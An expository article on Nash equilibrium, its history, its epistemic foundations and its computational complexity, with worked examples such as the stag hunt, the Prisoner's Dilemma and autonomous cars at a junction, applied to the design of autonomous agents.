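# Nash equilibrium and its limits as a guide for designing autonomous agents

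## Games, strategies and the definition of Nash equilibrium

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result of one agent's choice depends on what other agents choose, such as elections, auctions, wage bargaining and arms races. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. John Nash defined it in 1949 as a graduate student at Princeton. It is now the solution concept that economists apply most often, and biologists and political scientists use it too. The concept is also relevant to the design of autonomous agents, meaning programs or machines that choose their own actions. Even if their designers did not think of it that way, two such agents that meet in a market or on a road are players in a game.

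### Players, strategies and payoffs

A game consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff function for each player, which assigns a number to every combination of strategies the players might choose. In the stag hunt, for example, two hunters who have lost sight of each other must each decide whether to keep after a stag, which they can catch only together, or settle for a hare, which either can catch alone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives each hunter a payoff of 2 if both hunt the stag. A hunter who goes for the hare gets 1 whatever the other does, and a hunter who pursues the stag alone gets 0.

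The hunters choose simultaneously, meaning that neither knows the other's choice when making their own, even if they act at different times. In a game with a single move, a strategy is an action, such as hunting the stag. In a game with several moves, it is a complete plan that includes a response to anything the other players may do.

In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) also assumed that each player acts "without collaboration or communication with any of the others". Game theorists call such games non-cooperative. In *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994) instead define a cooperative game as one in which players can make enforceable agreements, and a non-cooperative game as one in which they cannot. Under that definition, the hunters may talk beforehand, but neither can hold the other to a promise.

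Payoff numbers represent how a player ranks the outcomes. Only their order matters unless players randomise, in which case the gaps between the numbers matter too, because a player has to weigh the size of a gain against its probability. In standard theory, payoffs are not comparable between players, so a payoff of 2 for each hunter does not mean that they benefit equally.

A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff given the other players' strategies. In the stag hunt, the best response to a partner who hunts the stag is to hunt it too, for a payoff of 2 rather than 1. If the partner hunts hare, the best response is to hunt hare as well, for a payoff of 1 rather than 0. An outcome is Pareto-dominated when another outcome is at least as good for every player and better for some. The outcome where both hunt hare is Pareto-dominated because both hunters would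 get more by hunting the stag together.

Players can also randomise. A mixed strategy picks each action with a set probability, and its payoff is the average of the actions' payoffs, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose one hunter tosses a fair coin to decide, while the other hunts the stag with probability 0.8. The coin-tosser's expected payoff is 0.5 × (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0) + 0.5 × 1 = 1.3. Always hunting the stag would bring 1.6, so the coin toss is not a best response.

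In other games, randomising is the only stable way to play. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins a point from the second if the coins match and loses a point to the second if they differ. Whatever they show, the loser would have done better to show the other face. But if each shows heads half the time, both have an expected score of 0, and neither can raise it by changing how often they show heads. If the second player showed heads 60% of the time, the first could show heads every time and expect to win 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points per round.

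### The definition

Let `s*` stand for a set of strategies, one per player, `s*_-i` for the strategies of everyone except player i, and `u_i` for the payoff function of player i. Then `s*` is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative strategy `s'` open to that player,

`u_i(s*) ≥ u_i(s', s*_-i)`

The left side is the player's payoff from keeping their strategy, and the right side is their payoff from a unilateral deviation, a change of strategy by one player while all the others keep theirs. Equivalently, every player's strategy is a best response to the other players' strategies. In *The Nash equilibrium*, Holt and Roth (2004) express this informally as what they call an announcement test, in which no player would want to reconsider if all the players announced their strategies at once.

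The inequality allows ties. In matching pennies, the pair of half-and-half mixtures is an equilibrium even though a player loses nothing by deviating, as long as the opponent sticks to the mixture. An equilibrium is strict when every unilateral deviation makes the deviator worse off, as when two hunters both go after the stag. Nash derived from the definition that a set of strategies is an equilibrium exactly when every action a player uses with positive probability is itself a best response, which gives a convenient check for mixed strategies. The coin-tossing hunter fails this check because half the time the coin selects the hare, which yields 1, while the stag would yield 1.6 on average.

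The definition considers only one player changing strategy at a time. It allows outcomes that two players could improve on by changing together, and outcomes that are bad for everyone. Two hunters who both go for the hare are therefore also in equilibrium. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

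In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the most famous game in game theory, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the original story, they are suspects in separate cells, and a prosecutor offers each leniency for testifying against the other. Defecting means testifying, and cooperating means staying silent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) has a second story that makes the payoffs easier to see. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one; Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Each must either keep their cap or give it to the other. If each player values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2, both end up with 2 if they swap and 1 if they keep their caps. If only one gives a cap away, that player has 0 and the other has 3.

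To find the equilibria one can go through the four outcomes and look for a player who would gain by switching alone.

| Row's choice | Column's choice | Payoffs (Row, Column) | Profitable unilateral deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 2, 2 | Either player gets 3 instead of 2 by defecting |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0, 3 | Row gets 1 instead of 0 by defecting |
| Defect | Cooperate | 3, 0 | Column gets 1 instead of 0 by defecting |
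| Defect | Defect | 1, 1 | None: a player who switches to cooperation gets 0 instead of 1 |

Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this game. It is Pareto-dominated by mutual cooperation, which would give each player 2 instead of 1.

Defection is a dominant strategy here, meaning it is better for a player than any alternative, whatever the other players do. A player with a dominant strategy does not need to predict the others' choices or know their payoffs. The stag hunt has no dominant strategy, because the right choice depends on what the partner does.

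These payoffs have a simple additive form. Each player's payoff equals 1, minus 1 if that player cooperates, plus 2 if the other player does. With c equal to 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection:

`u_i = 1 − c_i + 2c_j`

In the story of the caps, the 1 is the cap a player starts with, the −1 is the loss from giving it away, and the 2 is the gain from receiving the other player's cap. A player's choice affects their own payoff only through the term −c_i, so cooperating lowers their payoff by exactly 1 whatever the other player does, and raises the other player's by 2. With mixed strategies, if a player cooperates with probability p and the other, independently, with probability q, the first player's expected payoff is 1 − p + 2q, which is highest at p = 0 for every value of q. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, with or without randomising.

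Not every Prisoner's Dilemma has this form. The general definition requires only that a player's payoff is highest for defecting on a cooperator, followed in order by mutual cooperation, mutual defection and cooperating with a defector. If the payoff for defecting on a cooperator were 5 instead of 3, the game would still be a Prisoner's Dilemma, but a player would gain 3 by defecting against a cooperator and only 1 by defecting against a defector.

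### Where the idea came from

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the founding book of game theory. For games without binding agreements, it mainly covered two-person zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Matching pennies is zero-sum, but the stag hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma are not. Nash's definition covers any number of players and any payoffs. The French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot had applied the same idea in 1838 to firms that choose how much to produce, but did not state it for games in general.

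Nash arrived at Princeton in September 1948, aged twenty, and had the main result within fourteen months. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950), the first published version, is about a page long. It defines one set of strategies as "countering" another if each strategy in the first is a best response to the other players' strategies in the second. An equilibrium point is a set of strategies that counters itself. The longer 1951 paper contains the definition in its familiar form, a discussion of dominance, and an application to a simplified three-player poker game. Its second numerical example is a Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 10, 1, −1 and −10, though Nash drew no attention to it.

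Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, researchers at the US Air Force-funded RAND Corporation, doubted that equilibria were the natural solutions of games. In January 1950 they had two colleagues, economist Armen Alchian and mathematician John Williams, play a prisoner's dilemma 100 times for pennies. *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (Roth, 1993) gives the payoffs, which favoured the column player. When both players cooperated, Row earned half a cent and Column one cent. When both defected, Row earned nothing and Column half a cent. When only one defected, the defector earned one cent as Row or two cents as Column, and the cooperator lost a cent.

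In equilibrium, both players would have defected in every round, earning Row nothing and Column $0.50. If both had always cooperated, they would have earned $0.50 and $1.00. They actually earned $0.40 and $0.65. According to Stanford University's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment*, Row cooperated 68 times and Column 78 times. Together with the earnings, those counts imply that both cooperated in 60 rounds and both defected in only 14.

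The players also kept notes during play. Row at first expected both to defect, while Column saw the value of cooperation early and started to cooperate. After about ten rounds both were cooperating, but Row resented Column's larger share and defected from time to time, and Column punished each defection by defecting on the next move. After one of Row's defections, Column wrote "The stinker". Both cooperated in every round from 83 to 98. Row defected in round 99, and both defected in round 100, when no retaliation could follow.

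Flood and Dresher took this as evidence against the hypothesis that people tend to play equilibrium strategies. Flood (1958), in *Some Experimental Games*, proposed a "split-the-difference principle" to supplement the theory. In comments they printed with their report, Nash objected that the experiment was one long game with many moves, not a hundred separate tests. In such a game, a strategy includes reactions to the other player's past moves. Nash agreed that constant defection was still the only exact equilibrium, but thought nobody could be expected to reason it through over a hundred rounds. He was also struck by how poorly the two players had done: "One would have thought them more rational." Nash's objection is a good one, because the play of a single pair who could punish each other is weak evidence of how people play a dilemma once, against a stranger. Still, as Holt and Roth note,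 players in many later experiments have also managed to cooperate to some degree.

Albert Tucker, Nash's thesis adviser, saw the payoffs on a blackboard at RAND and, later in 1950, invented the story of the two prisoners for a talk to psychologists at Stanford. The name "prisoner's dilemma" seems to have first appeared in print in 1957, in a book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa.

### Prediction, advice and design

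The dispute over the experiment concerned equilibrium as a prediction of what players will do. Nash's 1950 thesis gives two reasons to expect equilibrium play, neither of which, Kuhn and colleagues point out, appears in his other publications. The first is that ideally rational players can work out what to expect of each other. The second, which Nash called "mass action", applies to populations of players who adjust to experience and doesn't require them to reason much. If players keep switching to strategies that have been giving higher payoffs, the process can settle only where no player can gain by switching. Both reasons support a prediction about behaviour, which observation can refute.

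Holt and Roth consider an adviser who tells every player in a game what to do. If the recommendations do not form an equilibrium, at least one player would do better by ignoring the advice while the others follow it. This argument is sound, but it does not extend to advice for a single player, whose best choice depends on what the others will do. Hunting the stag is part of an equilibrium, but it is bad advice for a hunter whose partner is chasing a hare. The Prisoner's Dilemma does not have this problem, because defection is the best response to either choice by the other player.

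An equilibrium can also be a designer's target. The established examples come from markets, where economists write the rules. The National Resident Matching Program, which assigns American medical graduates to hospital posts, uses an algorithm under which applicants do best to rank the posts in their true order of preference. The designer of an agent usually has less freedom, because the game already exists and the designer decides only how one of its players will choose. Agents are in equilibrium when no designer could raise the payoff of their own agent by reprogramming that agent alone. Designers can reach this target and still have reason to be unhappy with the result. Two agents that always defect against each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma are in equilibrium, but they get 1 each when 2 each was possible.

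An agent's payoff is whatever it was built to maximise, which need not be selfish in the everyday sense. For example, two charities might each build an agent to get as many people as possible vaccinated in its own district. Each agent holds a batch of doses that would do twice as much good in the other district. Each does best by its own measure if it keeps its batch and receives the other's, so the two agents face the same Prisoner's Dilemma as Bill and Rose. If the charities had built both agents to count vaccinations in the two districts together, each agent's payoff would be the sum of the two original payoffs, 2 + c_i + c_j. Sending the doses would then be the dominant strategy, and the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

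## What a Nash equilibrium guarantees and what it does not

Economists can use Nash's concept so widely because he proved that every finite game, meaning one with finitely many players who each have finitely many actions, has at least one equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies. This existence theorem does not guarantee that the equilibrium is good for the players or that reasonable players would reach it.

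### Why every finite game has an equilibrium

In the following game, Row chooses Top or Bottom and Column chooses Left or Right. Row's payoff comes first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 6 | 4, 2 |
| Bottom | 6, 0 | 0, 4 |

No pair of actions is stable. At Top and Left, Row would switch to Bottom to get 6 instead of 2. Column would then switch to Right, Row would go back to Top, and Column would go back to Left, where they started. Any equilibrium must therefore be mixed.

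Suppose Row plays Top with probability p and Column plays Left with probability q. Row expects 2q + 4(1 − q) = 4 − 2q from Top and 6q from Bottom. Row will mix the two only if they are equally good, so 4 − 2q = 6q and q = 1/2. Column expects 6p from Left and 2p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 2p from Right, which are equal when p = 1/2. In the game's only equilibrium, both players mix half and half and each expects a payoff of 3. Each player's probabilities have to leave the other player indifferent, so they come from the other player's payoffs.

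Nash proved the general result by treating the players' strategies as a point in space. In this game the point is (p, q), somewhere in a square with sides of length 1. Every point has a set of points that counter it, in the sense that they consist of best responses to it. The only counter to (0.2, 0.2), for example, is (1, 0): Row should play Top against a Column who rarely plays Left, and Column should play Right against a Row who rarely plays Top. The proof that some point counters itself, and is therefore an equilibrium, has four steps:

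1. Every point has at least one counter, because each player has finitely many actions and at least one of them must be best.
2. If two strategies are both best responses, so is any mixture of them. The set of counters is therefore convex, which means that it contains the whole line between any two of its points.
3. Payoffs vary continuously with the probabilities. If a sequence of points approaches a limit, and a sequence of their counters approaches a limit too, the second limit counters the first.
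4. The mathematician Shizuo Kakutani had shown in 1941 that a mapping with these properties, from a closed, bounded and convex region to sets within it, always has a fixed point, meaning a point that belongs to its own set.

In the example, the fixed point is (1/2, 1/2), where both players are indifferent, so every point in the square is a counter. Von Neumann reportedly said "That's just a fixed-point theorem" when Nash described the theorem to him in 1949.

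The theorem applies only to finite games. If two players can each name any number and the larger number wins, there is no equilibrium, because the loser could always have named a larger one. The proof also gives no practical method for finding an equilibrium, and computing one for a large game can take too long to be feasible.

### The guarantee in two-player zero-sum games

A player's maximin value is the highest expected payoff they can guarantee whatever the others do, and a maximin strategy is one that guarantees it. If Row plays Top with probability p in the game above, Row expects 6 − 4p against Left and 4p against Right. Row can guarantee only the smaller of these, which is largest when the two are equal, at p = 3/4. Both are then 3, so Row's maximin value is 3.

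Suppose we now change Column's payoffs, and only those, so that Column always gets minus what Row gets. The game is then zero-sum, and Column wants to keep Row's payoff down. By playing Left half the time, Column can hold Row to 3, because Top and Bottom then both yield 3. Row can secure 3, and Column can stop Row from getting more. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that these two figures coincide in every finite two-player zero-sum game. If u is Row's expected payoff, x is Row's mixed strategy and y is Column's,

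`max_x min_y u(x, y) = min_y max_x u(x, y) = v`

This is the minimax theorem, and v is the value of the game. As Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Minimax principle* points out, the equality is equivalent to the existence of a pair of strategies x* and y* such that, for every x and y,

`u(x, y*) ≤ u(x*, y*) ≤ u(x*, y)`

The first inequality means that Row cannot gain by deviating from x*. The second means that Column cannot gain by deviating from y*, since Column gains only what Row loses. The pair is therefore a Nash equilibrium. The second inequality also means that Row gets at least v by playing x*, even if Column deviates from y* by mistake or by design.

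Each player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, as Nash noted. The players also do not have to coordinate on one equilibrium, because any maximin strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any maximin strategy of the other. An agent that plays an equilibrium strategy therefore does not need to model its opponent, but it may miss chances to exploit a weak one. In matching pennies, a player who shows heads half the time expects 0 even against someone who always shows heads.

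### What an equilibrium strategy secures in other games

With Column's original payoffs, Row's equilibrium strategy is to play Top half the time. This earns Row 4 if Column plays Left but only 2 if Column plays Right, so it guarantees Row only 2, while playing Top with probability 3/4 still guarantees 3.

Row's payoffs are the same in both versions of the game, but Row's equilibrium strategy differs because it has to leave Column indifferent. In the zero-sum version, leaving Column indifferent also gives Row the same payoff against Left and Right, which protects Row whichever one Column plays. In the original game, the strategy that leaves Column indifferent gives Row different payoffs against Left and Right, so Row doesn't have that protection.

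Row's expected payoff in equilibrium is 3, the same as the maximin value. If Column mixes half and half, every strategy gives Row an expected payoff of 3, including the maximin strategy. Row can therefore switch to the maximin strategy without lowering its expected payoff if Column plays the equilibrium, and still expect at least 3 if Column does not. Sorin (2022), in *Value and Equilibrium*, describes a game with the same property, from the game theorists Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, and sees no strong reason to play the equilibrium strategy if the game is played only once. According to Ismail (2014), in *Maximin equilibrium*, the economist John Harsanyi recommended maximin strategies for such games in 1966, while Aumann and Maschler were unsure but leaned the same way.

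Maximin play also has a drawback. In this game, a player who expects the other to use a maximin strategy has a reason not to use one. Column's maximin strategy is to play Left with probability 1/4, which also secures 3. If both players use their maximin strategies, each gets 3. If only one of them switched, Row could get 3.5 by always playing Top, or Column could get 4.5 by always playing Left.

Ismail also shows that adding a seemingly harmless action can easily change the maximin strategy. Suppose each player has a third action that gives them 0 whatever the other does, and gives an opponent who chose one of the original actions slightly less than 0. The half-and-half equilibrium survives, because no player would give up an expected 3 to get 0. But the third action is now each player's maximin strategy, since it is the only one that cannot lead to a loss. Two cautious players therefore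 both get 0, each guarding against an action that the other could take only by giving up an expected 3.

Cautious play can also do better than equilibrium play, though neither rule is better in general. *Maximin vs Nash* (Seven, 2026) presents a game with three actions per player and a single equilibrium, where each player expects a payoff of 5.75. If both players use their maximin strategies instead, each is guaranteed 5.5 and expects 6.125.

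In every game, a player's equilibrium payoff is at least their maximin value, since otherwise they could gain by switching to a maximin strategy. But this payoff depends on the other players also using their equilibrium strategies. A hunter who goes after the stag gets 2 in equilibrium and 0 if the partner goes for a hare. Hunting the stag is the better choice only if the partner is more likely than not to do the same.

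The risk is greater when a player has no reason to keep to their part of the equilibrium. In another of Sorin's examples, Column gets 0 if Row plays Top and 1 if Row plays Bottom, whatever Column does. If Column plays Right, Row gets 10 from Top and 0 from Bottom. If Column plays Left, Row gets 0 from Top and 1 from Bottom. Top and Right form an equilibrium because neither player can gain by switching alone. But Column would like Row to expect Left, since Row would then choose Bottom. If Row knows Column's payoffs, Row would be unwise to count on Right.

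### Several equilibria and joint deviations

The stag hunt has two equilibria in which both hunters make the same choice, and a third in which each hunts the stag with probability 1/2 and expects a payoff of 1. Robert Wilson showed in 1971 that almost all finite games have an odd number of equilibria. That number can be large, and games that the same players repeat without a known end can have infinitely many equilibria.

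When a game has several equilibria, two players can each follow a different one and do badly, as when one of two oncoming drivers keeps left and the other keeps right. Thomas Schelling suggested in 1960 that people often solve this problem with information that the payoffs leave out, such as the names of the options or a shared past. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that mainstream game theory never incorporated these "focal points" into its formal structure, partly because they depend on the players' backgrounds. Sorin points out that Nash's thesis argued for equilibrium as a rational prediction only for games with a single equilibrium.

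A unique equilibrium can still be bad for everyone, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the definition requires only that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In 1959 Aumann proposed a stricter concept, strong equilibrium, in which no group of players can all do better by changing their strategies together while the other players keep theirs.

The stag equilibrium is strong, unlike the hare equilibrium. The Prisoner's Dilemma has no strong equilibrium, because its only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, which both players would gain by leaving together. More generally, all the players together count as a group, so a strong equilibrium is never an outcome that everyone would like to leave. Very few games of interest have a strong equilibrium, though they are more common in elections, where there are many more voters than possible results.

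One objection to strong equilibrium is that the group's new plan may itself be unstable. Two players who agreed to move from mutual defection to cooperation would each then want to defect. Douglas Bernheim, Bezalel Peleg and Michael Whinston therefore proposed a weaker requirement in 1987, coalition-proof equilibrium, which considers only joint deviations that the members would have no reason to abandon afterwards. Mutual defection meets this requirement, but the hare equilibrium does not, because two hunters who switched to the stag together would both want to stay with it.

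In a Nash equilibrium, a group of agents may still be able to gain by changing their strategies together, which matters to anyone who releases many copies of an agent. If one company controls a hundred trading programs, it can reprogram them all on the same day. The company may profit from doing so even if no single program could gain by changing alone.

### What rationality implies by itself

Bernheim and David Pearce showed independently in 1984 that players can all be rational, and all know that the others are rational, without ending up in a Nash equilibrium. In their analysis, a strategy is rationalizable if a player could choose it based on a belief about what the others will do that is consistent with everyone's rationality. The strategy must be a best response to that belief, and the belief may give weight only to strategies that are themselves best responses to beliefs of the same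 kind, and so on without end.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only defection is rationalizable, because cooperation is never a best response. In the game with Top, Bottom, Left and Right, every action is rationalizable. Row can play Top if Row expects Right, Column can play Right if Column expects Bottom, Row can play Bottom if Row expects Left, and Column can play Left if Column expects Top. The chain then repeats, and neither player has made a mistake in reasoning at any step.

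In the stag hunt, one hunter might go for the stag, expecting the other to join, while the other goes for a hare, expecting the first to hunt hare too. Both are rational, and each may know that the other is, but each has a false belief about what the other will do. Every strategy that forms part of a Nash equilibrium is rationalizable, but some rationalizable strategies are not part of any equilibrium, and rationalizability often rules out no strategies at all.

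Rationality here means what it ordinarily means for decisions under uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who held that a player should treat other people's acts like chance events, as facts about an uncertain world. Other players' payoffs matter only because they help predict what those players will do. On this view, equilibrium requires more than rationality, and game theorists have tried to work out what else it requires.

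### What players would have to know

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) begin *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* by noting that if every player is rational, knows their own payoffs and knows what the others have chosen, the players' choices form a Nash equilibrium. This follows from the definition, but players who choose simultaneously do not usually know each other's choices.

Aumann and Brandenburger call the probabilities a player assigns to the others' actions a conjecture. They interpret Row's mixed strategy as Column's conjecture about Row, so Row doesn't need to choose at random. "Half and half" means that Column thinks Row's two actions are equally likely. For two players, they prove that the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if each player knows both payoff functions, knows the other's conjecture and knows that the other is rational.

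To prove this, suppose Column thinks Row may play Top. Column knows that Row is rational, what Row's payoffs are, and what Row expects Column to do. Top must therefore be a best response to Row's expectation, or Column would have ruled it out. The same is true of every action that either player thinks the other may play with positive probability, so the players' expectations meet the definition of a mixed equilibrium.

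The players' conjectures about each other are in equilibrium, but their actions may not be. In the earlier game, Row and Column could each think the other equally likely to choose either action, and Row could then choose Bottom while Column chose Left. Row would get 6 and Column 0, and Column would regret its choice.

For three or more players, the conditions are much stronger. Players must still know each other's payoffs and that the others are rational, but their conjectures must now be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. They also need a common prior, meaning that their probabilities differ only because they have received different information.

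Aumann and Brandenburger show with an example that players can be rational, have a common prior and know each other's conjectures without their beliefs forming a Nash equilibrium. Rowena and Colin play matching pennies while a third player, Matt, chooses between a sure 2 and a bet that pays 3 if the coins match and nothing otherwise. Everyone thinks each coin is equally likely to show heads or tails. If the coins were independent, they would match half the time, so the bet would be worth 1.5 and Matt should take the sure 2. But Matt has information that makes a match three times as likely as a mismatch, so the bet is worth 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 and he rationally takes it. The players' beliefs about each single player agree, but they do not form a Nash equilibrium because Matt thinks Rowena's and Colin's choices are correlated.

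These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can also reach an equilibrium by accident. Real players may not meet the conditions often. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a car buyer who knows a salesman's statistics about customers, and so knows what the salesman expects, but they say they do not want to make too much of the example.

### Correlated equilibrium

Matt's case suggests a more general concept that allows for correlated choices. Aumann introduced one, the correlated equilibrium, in 1974. It is a distribution over joint actions in which each player, told only their own action, has no reason to depart from it. Hillas and Kohlberg (2002) describe it as keeping the self-enforcing aspect of Nash's idea while relaxing the assumption that players choose independently.

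Suppose two autonomous cars reach a junction at the same time, and each can yield or push through. If both yield, each gets 6. If only one yields, it gets 2 and the other gets 7. If both push through, each gets 0. The game has three equilibria. In two of them, one car yields and the other pushes through, and their payoffs total 9. The third is mixed: each car yields with probability 2/3, and their expected payoffs total about 9.3.

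A traffic signal can give the cars a higher total payoff than any Nash equilibrium of the game. The signal tells both cars to yield, the first to yield and the second to push through, or the reverse, each with probability 1/3. Each car receives only its own instruction. If a car is told to push through, the other will yield, so obeying brings 7 rather than 6. If a car is told to yield, the other is equally likely to yield or push through. Yielding is then worth (6 + 2)/2 = 4 and pushing through (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5, so obeying is again the better choice. Each car's expected payoff is 5, for a total of 10.

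A Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which one player's instruction carries no information about another's. Correlation does not help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player told to cooperate would gain 1 by defecting, whatever the other player had been told. The only correlated equilibrium is therefore mutual defection.

In 1987 Aumann gave a reason to regard correlated equilibrium, rather than Nash equilibrium, as the natural consequence of rationality. Suppose the players share a common prior over all possible states of the world, including what each of them does, and then receive different information. If every player in every state maximises expected payoff given their information, which Aumann called Bayesian rationality, then the distribution of their joint actions is a correlated equilibrium. This is because an action that is best given each piece of information that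 leads a player to choose it is also best for someone who knows only that the player is to choose it. No outside signal or mediator is needed, because the players' own information can correlate their actions.

Some critics objected that including a player's own action in the state of the world leaves the player no freedom to choose. Aumann and Brandenburger answer that players can do whatever they want, and that the state would have been different if they had chosen differently. The common prior seems to be a more serious weakness. Two agents from different companies, trained on different data, may disagree for reasons unrelated to what each has observed since. Without a common prior, Aumann's theorem does not apply, and common knowledge of rationality implies only that the agents' actions are rationalizable.

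### Whether an agreement enforces itself

If reasoning alone does not bring players to an equilibrium, they might talk beforehand and agree on one. Game theorists often describe an equilibrium as self-enforcing. They reason that once players have agreed on it, each will keep to it because the others will. *Strategic Equilibrium* (van Damme, 1994) treats "equilibrium" and "self-enforcing" as equivalent terms.

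Aumann (1990), in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing*, disputed this. His argument can be illustrated by a stag hunt with one change. Suppose a hunter who goes for a hare while the other goes for the stag gets 1.5, because there is no competition, but two hunters who both go for hares still get 1 each. Hunting the stag together still gives each of them 2 and is still an equilibrium. But each hunter now wants the other to go for the stag, whatever he plans to do himself. If he plans to hunt the stag, he needs the other's help, and if he plans to hunt a hare, he gets more without competition. He would therefore agree to hunt the stag in either case, so his agreement gives no information about what he will do.

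Defenders of agreements can answer that a hunter who expects the partner to believe the promise does better by keeping it, since joining the partner brings 2 and cheating brings only 1.5. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly suggests that talking before an ordinary stag hunt can reassure the players that the risk is low, though it questions whether this works in general. The defenders' answer shows that trust would be consistent if it existed, but not that the promise creates it, because a hunter who expects disbelief would go for a hare after making the same promise.

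How much trust hunters need depends on the payoffs. In the original stag hunt, a hunter should hunt stag if the partner is at least 50% likely to do so. In the changed version, hunting stag is worth 2r and hunting hare is worth 1.5r + (1 − r), where r is the probability that the partner hunts stag, so a hunter should hunt stag only if r is at least 2/3. The original game also gives a hare hunter no motive to mislead, since the hare is worth 1 whatever the partner does. An agreement to hunt stag is therefore more credible in the original game, even though both games have the same pure-strategy equilibria, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare.

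## Whether agents can compute or learn an equilibrium

Nash's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists but gives no practical way to find one. An agent can play its part in an equilibrium only if it can compute that part or learn it from experience. Computer scientists have strong evidence that no fast general method of computing an equilibrium exists, and game theorists have proved limits on what learning can achieve.

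### Why an equilibrium is hard to compute

An algorithm counts as efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. The class P contains the problems that an efficient algorithm can solve, and NP contains those whose solutions an efficient algorithm can check. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete. An efficient algorithm for any one of them would give efficient algorithms for all of NP, but most researchers believe no such algorithm exists.

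Two-player zero-sum games are easy by this standard, because finding a maximin strategy is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. Finding an equilibrium in other games seems to be hard, but probably not NP-complete. NP-complete problems are hard because they may have no solution. A typical one asks for true and false values that satisfy a logical formula, and some formulas have none. If formulas could be translated efficiently into games, an equilibrium of the corresponding game would be a short proof that a formula has no solution, but complexity theorists doubt that such short proofs always exist.

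Christos Papadimitriou therefore defined a separate class, PPAD, in the 1990s for problems where a certain kind of argument guarantees a solution. The argument can be illustrated with a huge set of points connected by one-way arrows, where each point has at most one arrow leading in and one leading out. The arrows form separate paths and loops, and any path that has a start must also have an end. Given the start of one path, the task is to find its end or an endpoint of another path. Two small programs give the next and previous points, but there are 2^n points, each labelled with n bits, so following the path can take exponentially long. PPAD contains every problem that translates efficiently into this one, and a problem in PPAD is PPAD-complete if the path problem also translates efficiently into it.

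In 2005 Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium to within a small error is PPAD-complete in games with four or more players. They built games in which the players do arithmetic. Suppose players x, y, z and w each choose "stop" or "go", and x, y and z choose "go" with probabilities X, Y and Z. Player w's expected payoff is XY from stopping and Z from going, and z is rewarded for doing the opposite of w. If Z were greater than XY, w would go and z would stop, so Z would be 0, which can't be greater than XY. If Z were less than XY, w would stop and z would go, so Z would be 1, which can't be less than XY. So Z = XY in every equilibrium. A network of such players can carry out a long calculation, and the researchers arranged the calculation so that any equilibrium reveals the end of a path.

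Chen and Deng (2005), in *Settling the Complexity of 2-Player Nash-Equilibrium*, proved within months that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete even with two players. Many had expected two-player games to be easier, partly because they always have an equilibrium with rational probabilities, while some three-player games have only irrational ones.

This means a designer can't expect an agent to solve every game efficiently unless P equals PPAD. The result concerns the worst case, and standard algorithms often solve moderately sized games quickly. The problem also doesn't arise if the agent will face only zero-sum games against one opponent. But Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026) proved that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete when each side of a zero-sum game is a team of agents who share a goal but cannot coordinate perfectly. Finding the equilibrium with the highest total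 payoff is harder still. It is NP-hard (at least as hard as any problem in NP).

### Approximate equilibria and the results of 2026

Agents might aim for only an approximate equilibrium. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, an ε-approximate equilibrium is one in which no player can gain more than ε by changing only its own strategy. Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta showed in 2003 that every two-player game with N actions per player has an ε-approximate equilibrium in which each player randomizes over only about (log N)/ε² actions. An algorithm can find it by trying all strategies of this kind, in roughly N^((log N)/ε²) steps. For a fixed ε, this is quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

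Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, proved that this is about the best possible for some small fixed ε, assuming that PPAD-complete problems take essentially exponential time (the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD).

The best polynomial-time guarantee for two players had been that neither could gain more than about 1/3 of the payoff range by switching strategies. *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) lowered that bound to about 0.31 with an algorithm that OpenAI's Codex helped to develop. This is an advance in theory, but a player could still be missing out on almost a third of the range.

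The other results make the problem look harder. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, 2026) showed that the 2003 method is also close to optimal as ε shrinks, so halving the permitted error does multiply the exponent by about four. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed that for any fixed ε below 1, some fixed number of players makes the problem too hard for polynomial time. With enough players, no polynomial-time method can guarantee even that nobody could gain more than 0.99.

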